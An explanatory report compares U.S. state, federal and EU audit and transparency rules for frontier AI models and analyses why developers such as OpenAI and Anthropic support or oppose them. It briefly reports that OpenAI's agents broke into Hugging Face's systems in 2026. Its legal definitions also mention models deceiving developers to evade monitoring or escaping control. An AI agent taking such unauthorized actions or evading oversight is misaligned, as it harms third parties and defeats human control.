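# Why AI developers support or oppose early audit and transparency requirements for frontier models

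## What the rules require and which companies took which side

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those that power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a handful of companies can afford to train one. Since 2024, legislators in the United States and the European Union have proposed or passed rules requiring these companies to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and, in the newest measures, admit outside auditors. Anthropic has endorsed some of these rules, while Meta refused to sign a European code that most of its competitors signed. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that required audits, but in 2026 it backed a federal verification mandate.

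Legislators need a test that a company can apply before it knows how capable its next model will be, so most use the amount of computing power that goes into training. Illinois sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations by chips, according to Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies. California and New York use the same figure. Illinois also considers revenue, placing its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual gross revenues above $500 million. A small laboratory that crossed the computing threshold would face lighter obligations.

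The rules address rare and very large harms. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Bias, copyright and most consumer harms fall outside this definition.

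### What a developer has to do

The American state laws all require large developers to publish a safety framework, which is the developer's own plan for assessing and limiting severe risks. In Illinois, the plan must set out the developer's risk thresholds, mitigations, incident response procedures and security for unreleased model weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run the model). The developer writes the plan, and the law makes it binding. Anthropic, explaining how it complies with California's SB 53, approves of the flexibility the law gives developers in implementing their safety measures. But a developer can limit its obligations by promising little, unless a regulator sets a minimum. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set one.

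A transparency report covers a single model, and the developer publishes it at or before release. It states the model's intended uses and restrictions and, for large developers in Illinois, summarizes the risk assessments and their results. Cooley notes that developers can meet many of these requirements with the system cards they already publish.

An Illinois developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The deadline is 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of being killed or badly hurt. The federal bill has the same deadlines. Its list of incidents includes theft of model weights and loss of control of a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

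These requirements all rely on what the developer says about itself. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the company follows the law and its own framework. The Illinois auditor evaluates whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute, examines its internal controls and lists material deviations. A technical assessment is an outside test of what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

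Suppose a framework commits a developer to asking each new model fifty questions about pathogens before release. A compliance auditor would check that staff asked all fifty and acted on the answers as the framework prescribes. An outside team doing a technical assessment would try to get dangerous help from the model any way it could. The company could pass the audit and still release a model that fails the technical assessment if the framework chose the wrong questions.

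The FRONTIER Act adds a review that falls between the two. It would license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that judge whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations are adequate. The bill calls this an "assessment", but it covers the company's whole system of risk management, and hands-on testing of a model would be only one of the methods. The standard of adequacy is also peculiar, because mitigation is acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier would have to estimate both.

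### The measures and their status

| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Who is covered | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, annual outside audit, incident reports | Up to 10% of the model's training compute cost; 30% for later violations |
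| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (EU) | Published July 10, 2025; voluntary route to showing compliance with the binding AI Act | Signatories; the safety chapter concerns models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation, copyright policy, safety framework, outside evaluation with exceptions, incident reports | None under the Code; the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
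| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 1, 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection; no audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025, later amended; takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, registration; no audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
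| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 6, 2026; audits from January 1, 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus registration and an annual compliance audit | The attorney general enforces the law; amounts not established |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Final status of the September 2026 bills not established | Bodies that verify or audit AI | Accreditation of independent verifiers (SB 813); enrollment of AI auditors (AB 1405) | Not established |
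| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced July 23, 2026; not passed, and under revision | Above 10²⁶ operations, with two higher tiers by revenue and spending | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, annual compliance audit, licensed verification for the top tier | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for breach of an emergency order |
| White House Accord (federal) | Signed September 29, 2026; voluntary | Six signatory companies | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | None |

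Cooley describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification. That is accurate for enacted American laws, since neither California nor New York requires an audit. But California's legislature had already tried to require annual audits by passing SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

The AI Act binds every company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, and the Code gives companies one way to show that they comply. A company that declines to sign the Code must still comply with the Act and prove it another way. SB 813 and AB 1405 would regulate auditors, but they matter to developers because an audit requirement depends on who qualifies to carry it out.

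Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, which has no legal force. The Associated Press reported its main commitments in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

### How the federal bill would work

The FRONTIER Act is the most demanding American proposal still under consideration, and the debate over audits increasingly focuses on it. The bill would impose its lightest duties, such as transparency reports and incident reports, on every frontier developer. Large frontier developers would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual compliance audit. The bill defines them as companies that, over the previous 36 months, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The top tier, "very large" developers, covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue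 and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period.

These thresholds differ from the state ones. A start-up that had spent $2 billion over three years and earned $60 million would owe an annual audit under the federal bill. Illinois would not require one, because the company's revenue is far below $500 million a year. The federal test thus gives more weight to how much a company spends and less to whether it has customers.

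At least once every six months, a licensed verifier would send a report on a very large developer to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. The company would have fourteen days to say in writing what it will do about the recommended corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. Within thirty days of receiving the original report, the company would have to publish a redacted copy and send the department its own account. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, at first by a provisional order that lapses after at most 45 days. According to a July summary of the bill by the Office of Lori Trahan (2026), no federal body could restrict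 a model on those grounds in any other way.

Large developers would have to complete their first compliance audit a year after enactment. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest companies would have to hire a verifier within a year after it licenses the first one with capacity for the work. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, and the department used its full 180 days and then licensed such a verifier immediately, those companies would have until about July 2028 to hire one.

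The bill's most contested clause, Section 9, would preempt state law by barring states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that merely use AI, and their protections for minors. Trahan's office said the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

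Some of the public argument still refers to the discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. That draft would have preempted state laws on how companies build models. The preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, was still attacking a three-year provision in December. Section 9 of the bill introduced in July covers a narrower subject than the draft, but it has no expiry date and so could last longer.

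The clause may be replaced. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that proposes "floor preemption" instead, which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave stricter ones in place. The outline would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

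In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined bill. As of December 2, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, so the binding American rules are still state rules. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Democrats will then control both chambers, with a Republican still in the White House. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects pressure for frontier safety rules but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

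### The record of company positions

Companies state their positions through letters to legislators, signatures, public statements and the trade associations they pay for. TechNet, an association of technology executives, issued its own statement on the FRONTIER Act, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association campaigns for a single national rulebook. Neither association's position should be attributed to a member company, since members often disagree and an association may settle on a position that some of them would not take alone. The Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* collects praise for the FRONTIER Act from policy groups and researchers. It quotes none of the six developers below, but their absence doesn't show whether they support or oppose the bill.

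| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Leaned in favor after amendments (letter, August 2024) | Opposed (letter, August 2024) | Sought amendments | Sought amendments | Objected (letter, 2024) | Owner Elon Musk backed it in a post |
| EU Code | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused to sign | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
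| SB 53 | Endorsed (September 2025) | Asked that EU or federal commitments count as compliance (letter, August 2025) | Not established | Not established | Called it a positive step after it became law | Not established |
| RAISE Act | Welcomed the signing | Welcomed the signing | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| SB 315 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
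| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not established | Backed a bill to accredit verifiers (September 2026) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| FRONTIER Act | Asked Congress for mandatory independent tests (June 2026); view of the bill not established | Backed the verification clause (September 2026) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
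| White House Accord | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not a signatory | Signed | Signed |

A company may well have taken a position even where the table says "not established". The most evidence is available for Anthropic and OpenAI, and there is little for Google and Microsoft after 2025, so any claim that "the industry" supports or opposes audits depends more on those first two companies than it may appear to.

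Anthropic has the most consistent record of support. In 2024 it cautiously supported the amended SB 1047, telling Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 more clearly, though it said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. The company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, both said AI was moving too fast to wait. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company asked Congress to require independent safety tests of developers' most powerful models, a stronger requirement than any in SB 53.

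Meta and xAI don't fit clearly on either side. Meta refused the European Code outright, then spoke well of SB 53 after Newsom signed it. Musk supported SB 1047, which carried far heavier penalties than the state laws that followed, yet xAI accepted only one chapter of the Code and later sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a broader law. The companies came closest to agreement on the unenforceable White House Accord, which five of the six signed.

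OpenAI's position has changed the most clearly. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047 in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. A year later it asked California to accept commitments made elsewhere instead of requiring separate state compliance. By June 2026 it had published a blueprint for federal legislation, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) lists third-party audits among the blueprint's most important requirements. In September it backed a California bill to accredit verifiers and, a week later, the verification clause of the FRONTIER Act. Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026), relaying Politico, described OpenAI's support for that clause as its first for a specific federal mandate of outside review. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said OpenAI had told one of the bill's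 sponsors that it could support the mechanism. The newspaper's headline also names Anthropic and Google DeepMind as supporters of mandatory audits, but a headline is weak evidence of where a company stands on a particular bill.

This change is somewhat smaller than it looks. OpenAI argued in 2024 that the federal government should handle frontier safety, and a federal mandate fits that view. Besides audits, SB 1047 included provisions such as a shutdown requirement and penalties tied to the cost of training, so opposing the bill did not necessarily mean opposing outside review. However, a preference for federal rules does not fully explain the change, because the accreditation bill was a state measure. In September, Lehane endorsed one mechanism in a bill that would also have displaced state rules on audits. Trahan's rewrite would keep the stricter state rules, and it is not yet known whether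 OpenAI would support verification on those terms.

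## The case developers make for binding requirements

OpenAI supported outside review before the FRONTIER Act. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires an annual compliance audit, before the legislature passed it in May 2026 (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). Both companies also testified for it (Shaw Local, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, 2026). They argue that such laws make existing good practice compulsory, hold competitors to it, give governments grounds to trust the technology and avoid conflicting state rules. Critics say the laws also serve the companies' commercial interests.

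### Making existing practice compulsory

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying the bill would formalize what the company and many other frontier developers already did. It pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety plan, and said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, made the same case for SB 315 in a statement to NBC News, relayed by Infobae's *Illinois aprueba una ley pionera sobre seguridad para regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026). He said the bill helps turn practices that leading laboratories follow voluntarily into a standard for every leading developer.

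Anthropic argues that a law is needed even if the leading companies already do these things, because voluntary practice can lapse. In December 2025 it wrote that SB 53 stops companies from quietly dropping their commitments once models become more capable or competition intensifies. Dario Amodei had made a similar argument that June in the *New York Times*. He wrote that his competitors were disclosing their safety tests, but that their incentive to do so might change as models grew more powerful (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*).

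The law doesn't hold Anthropic to everything it has promised, though. The company wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and similar laws, but it describes its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Anthropic can still withdraw any commitment that appears only in the older policy. In Illinois, developers must also update their frameworks every year, so the law is better at preventing them from weakening their commitments quietly than from doing so openly.

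Amodei had another reason to prefer rules built on existing practice. He told KQED that SB 1047 would have required compliance with precise tests that could soon go out of date (KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). SB 53 avoided that problem by being flexible.

The argument from existing practice doesn't cover audits. Fernandez cited publishing a safety framework, reporting transparently and protecting whistleblowers as examples of what laboratories already do. He mentioned audits separately, as something Illinois would be the first state to require. After the House vote, he instead defended the bill by saying that "enforceable accountability" mattered more as models grew more powerful (CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*).

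In December 2025, Anthropic wanted a federal transparency standard made up of "flexible, lightweight requirements". Six months later, it called for going "beyond transparency" to binding regulation, as Quartz (2026) reported, and wrote in its Advanced AI Framework that "self-assessment is not enough".

The legislative record supports the companies' claim that the enacted laws resemble what they were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state legislation by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills failed and that more modest ones reflecting industry practice became law. This suggests that the leading developers had to change little to comply. The comparison doesn't explain why legislators stopped there. They may have copied existing practice because it was workable, or because they couldn't pass requirements that went further.

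### Competition and the temptation to skip tests

Anthropic also defended SB 53 as a way to create a level playing field. Without it, the company said, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

A simple example shows how this could happen even if every developer would rather live in a world where everyone tests. Suppose two developers are preparing rival models, and each must decide whether to run a full set of safety tests. Testing takes time and money. If both skip it, accidents and lost public trust leave both worse off than if both had tested. The numbers are illustrative and show what one developer earns:

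| | Its rival tests | Its rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 3 | 1 |
| It skips | 4 | 2 |

If the rival tests, the developer earns 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If the rival skips, the developer earns 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. Either way, the developer earns 1 more by skipping. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip and each earns 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had tested. A promise to test does not solve the problem, because each still earns more by breaking the promise.

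Now suppose a law requires testing and fines developers caught skipping it. The expected fine is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. Testing is the better choice only when the expected fine is greater than 1, the amount a developer gains by skipping. With a fine of 2, the chance of detection must exceed 50%. If the regulator catches only one violator in four, the expected fine is 0.5 and skipping is still the better choice, but catching three in four raises the expected fine to 1.5 and makes testing better.

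The economic case for audits is that they raise the chance of detecting a skipped test. A regulator that relies on companies' own reports may learn of one only through a whistleblower or an accident, whereas an auditor checks the records every year. A larger fine can partly make up for a low chance of detection. If the fine is 10 times the cost of testing, any chance of detection above 10% makes testing less expensive than skipping it. But if the fine is less than the cost of testing, skipping the test saves money even when an auditor is certain to detect it.

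The Illinois fines look small by this standard. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News. A company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million a year takes in $3 million in a little over two days. If skipping a test is worth more than that to the company, the fine for a single violation won't deter it even when detection is certain, though fines for multiple violations, lost contracts or public embarrassment might. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million per violation per day would put more pressure on developers, since a 90-day violation could cost $90 million.

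In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) asked for penalties that rise with repeated violations and with a company's global annual revenue. Tying penalties to revenue fits the example, because the gain from releasing a model early is likely to grow with the size of the business. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation published the same month, calls for "enforceable consequences" but proposes no scale for them.

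The law also has to cover both competitors. If it covers only one, and the expected fine is large enough to make that developer test, the uncovered rival skips testing and earns 4. The covered developer earns 1, less than the 2 it would have earned with no law. A company that intends to test therefore has good reason to want the requirement extended to every serious competitor, including those that now do less.

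However, Anthropic said the leading laboratories were already testing without a legal duty to do so. The gain from skipping tests may therefore be smaller today than the example assumes, perhaps because developers fear accidents or want to keep employees who care about safety. The companies are mainly concerned about the future. In endorsing SB 53, Anthropic warned of growing incentives to cut back but gave no example of a laboratory that had done so. OpenAI likewise predicts in its blueprint that competition will intensify as AI systems speed up the development of their successors (recursive self-improvement).

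Competition can also push companies toward more scrutiny. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then made a similar pledge, according to Diario Libre. Both pledges were voluntary, and each company could withdraw its own if the other did. A member of Trahan's staff told Politico that the following weeks would be decisive for turning such pledges into industry-wide rules.

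### Trust from governments and customers

Buyers of a frontier model can't easily check the developer's safety claims. They usually have no access to the developer's internal tests, and few have the staff to repeat them. An outside review gives them evidence beyond the developer's own claims.

OpenAI applies this argument mostly to governments. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, wrote that consistent testing would help get advanced models to government agencies, defenders of critical infrastructure, allies and other trusted partners. The June blueprint goes further. It proposes that federal agencies ban from government computers any frontier system that lacks a recognized safety evaluation, and stop buying products that rely on such systems for sensitive work. Developers would then need an evaluation to sell to one of the largest customers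 in the world.

Anthropic's framework focuses more on making outside review credible. The evaluator would see the developer's latest risk report unredacted, work with its most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish its own view of the report, including any disagreement about the level of risk. Confidentiality rules would protect trade secrets and national security information, but the developer generally couldn't stop the evaluator from publishing its concerns.

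A predictable process would also help developers deal with government. On June 12, 2026, U.S. export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models, and it restored access only on July 1 (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). In July, Lehane complained that government officials were testing models before they had finished the federal framework for testing them. A company facing such uncertainty may well prefer a demanding test with known rules to an easier one that officials can change without notice.

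The companies say less about private customers. OpenAI's blueprint mentions that businesses need reliable information about how developers build and test frontier models. This is plausible, but neither company shows that audited developers win more business. The trust argument is therefore stronger for government contracts, where an evaluation could become a formal requirement, than for private customers.

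### One standard in place of many

Both companies would prefer a national law to separate state ones, but in 2025 Anthropic fought an attempt to block state laws before a national one was in place. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that it was lobbying members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have barred states from regulating AI. The lobbying hurt the company politically by angering Trump administration staff. Amodei objected that a ten-year moratorium with no federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

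OpenAI's answer to the same problem is reverse federalism, in which states would pass matching laws and refine the common model, creating what Lehane calls a "de facto national standard". Congress would then adopt that model for the whole country and preempt state laws on the same risks. Lehane said states should all require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. In his account, California supplied the disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added verification.

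Some evidence suggests that this path can work. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, found that the draft borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws and from the Illinois bill, which was then awaiting signature. The firm identified the Illinois audit as the closest state parallel to the draft's independent verification organizations. State laws gave federal drafters a text to work from, though Congress has not yet passed the result.

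Lehane warned that without discipline the country would get a patchwork of state laws that regulators would struggle to enforce and that would divert resources from safety. The three state laws don't yet look much like that. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), they share a core template, and the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two. Where two states' duties differ, a company can satisfy both by meeting the stricter rule. An incident report that meets Illinois's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day one, and commissioning an audit for Illinois breaks no rule in California. Companies still face extra paperwork, but that is a smaller problem than laws that contradict one another.

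Lehane's concern that a patchwork would be especially costly for small companies also fits these laws poorly, because the heaviest duties in all three states begin at $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI itself told Illinois legislators that focusing on the most capable models would allow smaller companies to thrive.

The better argument for a single standard concerns what state legislatures might do next, which Lehane calls "policy creep". He doesn't want states managing major national security risks or carrying out highly technical reviews, which he would leave to federal experts with access to classified information. So for OpenAI, the shared model sets both a minimum and a limit for state law. It isn't clear who decides what belongs in that model. Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of start-ups called the American Innovators Network, told Illinois legislators that adding audits threatened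 the common standard, but two months later Lehane described audits as an essential part of it.

### What the two companies ask of Congress

The two companies published their federal proposals eight days apart in June 2026. Both proposals would require outside scrutiny, but they differ most on what government could do if the results were alarming, and Anthropic narrowed its position in a draft bill that reached the press in October.

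| | OpenAI's blueprint, June | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October (as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Federal evaluation before release, annual compliance audits and periodic technical assessments | Regular review by at least one independent evaluator | Periodic review by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| Power to stop a model | None for the federal evaluator | A government agency, either directly or through a court | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the department's request |
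| Grounds for stopping it | None | Missing or inadequate reviews, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| State laws | Preemption of laws on the same risks | Preemption only under a rigorous federal law, and only for the functions it covers | Preemption of rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |

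The federal evaluator in OpenAI's plan is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests frontier models by agreement with developers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. CAISI could "recommend mitigations" but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

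Under these terms, much depends on CAISI's budget. An understaffed office would miss deadlines, and each missed deadline would allow a model to be released untested. Khan (2026) made this point for the Institute for Security and Technology in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary named after the blueprint. She also worried that if Congress preempted state laws before CAISI's methods existed, developers would face neither working state rules nor a working federal system. OpenAI's text proposes preemption once a comprehensive federal framework is "in place", but it doesn't specify whether that means enacted or operating.

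The blueprint does contain an indirect sanction. If CAISI ran out of time and a model was released without its evaluation, federal agencies couldn't use the model unless another recognized evaluator had examined it. That might matter a great deal to companies that want government contracts and very little to others.

By September OpenAI was using firmer language. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it wanted independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". A gate could be a test that a model must pass or only one that it must undergo, and the June blueprint supports the weaker meaning. OpenAI also backed only parts of the FRONTIER Act (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), so although it supports the verifiers, it may not accept the Commerce Secretary's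 power to suspend a model after a verifier's warning.

Anthropic's June proposal is more tentative than its reputation suggests. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) described Amodei as proposing mandatory outside testing that would let governments block risky deployments, and Khan compared the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. In the framework itself, Anthropic wrote that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, but it offered legislators a set of options for doing so and suggested they could start with a lighter approach.

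Under one option, an agency could act against a developer that failed to publish its required reports, hired an unqualified evaluator or denied the evaluator enough time or access. It could also act if an assessment found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards running. The agency could fine the company, bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also listed ways to limit these powers, such as making the agency sue for every remedy, with temporary measures available when a catastrophic risk was imminent.

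The court requirement predates the October draft, as do the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, which come from the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53 that Anthropic had already recommended. The draft changed the role of imminence. In June, imminent danger was a reason to let the government act before a court had ruled. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that, under the draft obtained by Politico, the government could block a model only if the danger was imminent. A missing report or a poorly qualified evaluator would no longer be enough on its own.

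An evaluator might conclude that a model would significantly help a skilled team build a biological weapon, but that the team would need a year to do it. The agency could have stopped further deployments under the broadest June option, whereas the October draft would require the Commerce Department to convince a judge that the danger was imminent, even though it was a year away.

Anthropic's idea of involving judges predates the June suspension of its models. The company published the framework, with its court option, on June 10, two days before the suspension began. The suspension could still have persuaded Anthropic to choose that option over the others. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, which would make another suspension less likely.

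Anthropic told Reuters that its October draft bill represents the proposals in its June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That claim is largely accurate on testing, disclosure and outside evaluation, but harder to defend on preemption. In June the company said Congress should displace state law only through a regime that met or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework. If direct agency power to prohibit deployments counts as one of those measures, the draft falls short of Anthropic's condition for preemption. Anthropic could reply that the June framework offered court enforcement as a legitimate choice.

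Preemption on Anthropic's terms could also weaken some existing duties. The June framework proposed a 15-day deadline for incident reports, the same as California's. If Congress adopted it and preempted state reporting rules, Illinois would lose its shorter deadline.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It is indeed weaker on blocking models. Both measures depend on a warning of imminent risk, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order without first going to a judge. In November Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft, so its terms may change. As it stands, it would let the government stop a model in some circumstances,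 which OpenAI's blueprint would never let CAISI do.

### Why OpenAI changed its position

One obvious explanation for OpenAI's change is that its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between July 11 and 13, 2026. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers the attack. Such an incident could easily persuade a developer that it needed outside scrutiny, or needed to be seen accepting some.

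The attack on Hugging Face cannot have caused the first steps toward binding requirements, which came before it. OpenAI testified for SB 315 in May, and the Illinois House passed the bill on May 27. The June blueprint already asked Congress to require annual audits, periodic technical assessments and a federal evaluation before release. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, five days before the attack began. Lehane's post on reverse federalism appeared on July 15, a day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and five days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

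The attack could have influenced OpenAI's endorsements in September, when the company had a public failure to answer for. But most of what it endorsed was already in the June blueprint. The attack explains OpenAI's urgency and its willingness to endorse a particular bill better than it explains the company's acceptance of mandatory outside review.

SB 1047's heavier penalties may explain part of the change. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, a first fine could have reached $100 million, compared with $3 million for a violation in Illinois. But penalties don't explain OpenAI's behavior in 2025. SB 53 had smaller fines than SB 315 and no audit requirement, yet OpenAI still sought an alternative to complying with each state's rules separately. A company concerned only with the burden of each bill should have found SB 53 easier to support than SB 315.

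A change in the politics of AI fits the May endorsement better. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) described a remarkable shift in the policy debate after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, a model whose cyber capabilities alarmed officials who had previously dismissed such risks. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 the following month. But it had already welcomed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, which suggests that it was moving toward supporting such laws before April, although welcoming a law the governor has signed is easier than supporting a bill that legislators could still reject.

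Backing SB 315 may also have helped OpenAI repair the damage from its earlier support for a different Illinois bill, which would have shielded AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm. Lehane later called the company's blanket support for that bill an oversight and said it had never supported the liability shield (WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*). This would explain OpenAI's choice of bill in Illinois, but not the wider federal program it published in June.

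The most convincing explanation is that OpenAI was running out of alternatives. When it wrote to California in August 2025, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was law, and a company could still hope that federal action would make state rules unnecessary. Both were law by the end of the year. A presidential order in December tried to discourage state AI laws by withholding broadband money, but by June 2026 the administration's preemption effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. With two similar state laws in place and no federal replacement close to passage, supporting a third that followed the same model was a practical way to get something near a national standard. This fits OpenAI's public explanation, in which Lehane presented matching state laws as the next best thing to a federal law.

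None of this fully explains OpenAI's support for audits, because the company could have asked Illinois to copy California's law without adding them. OpenAI may have concluded that outside review was coming anyway, or it may have become persuaded that it was worthwhile. The dates are consistent with both explanations.

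## The case developers and trade groups make against them

OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315, but five of the industry's trade associations raised objections to it in May and June 2026: TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Consumer Technology Association and NetChoice, a lobby for internet companies. Many of their arguments date from 2024, when OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote to California legislators about SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, as well as submit to audits, so an argument that worked against it may be weaker against the Illinois law.

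### Vague duties and missing auditors

Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". NetChoice told a House committee in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that nobody has written such standards for frontier safety and that no recognized body certifies auditors. Companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. CCIA (2026) asked Governor Pritzker to veto the bill for the same reason. It wanted Illinois to follow Virginia, which had told a state agency to study whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether a state could license verifiers.

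Critics had a better case in mid-May, when the bill was less clear about who could audit. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, complained that nothing would stop his next-door neighbor from doing the job, Capitol News Illinois reported. The Senate then amended the bill and passed a version that requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and bars financial ties between auditor and developer. TechNet still objected that private firms would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

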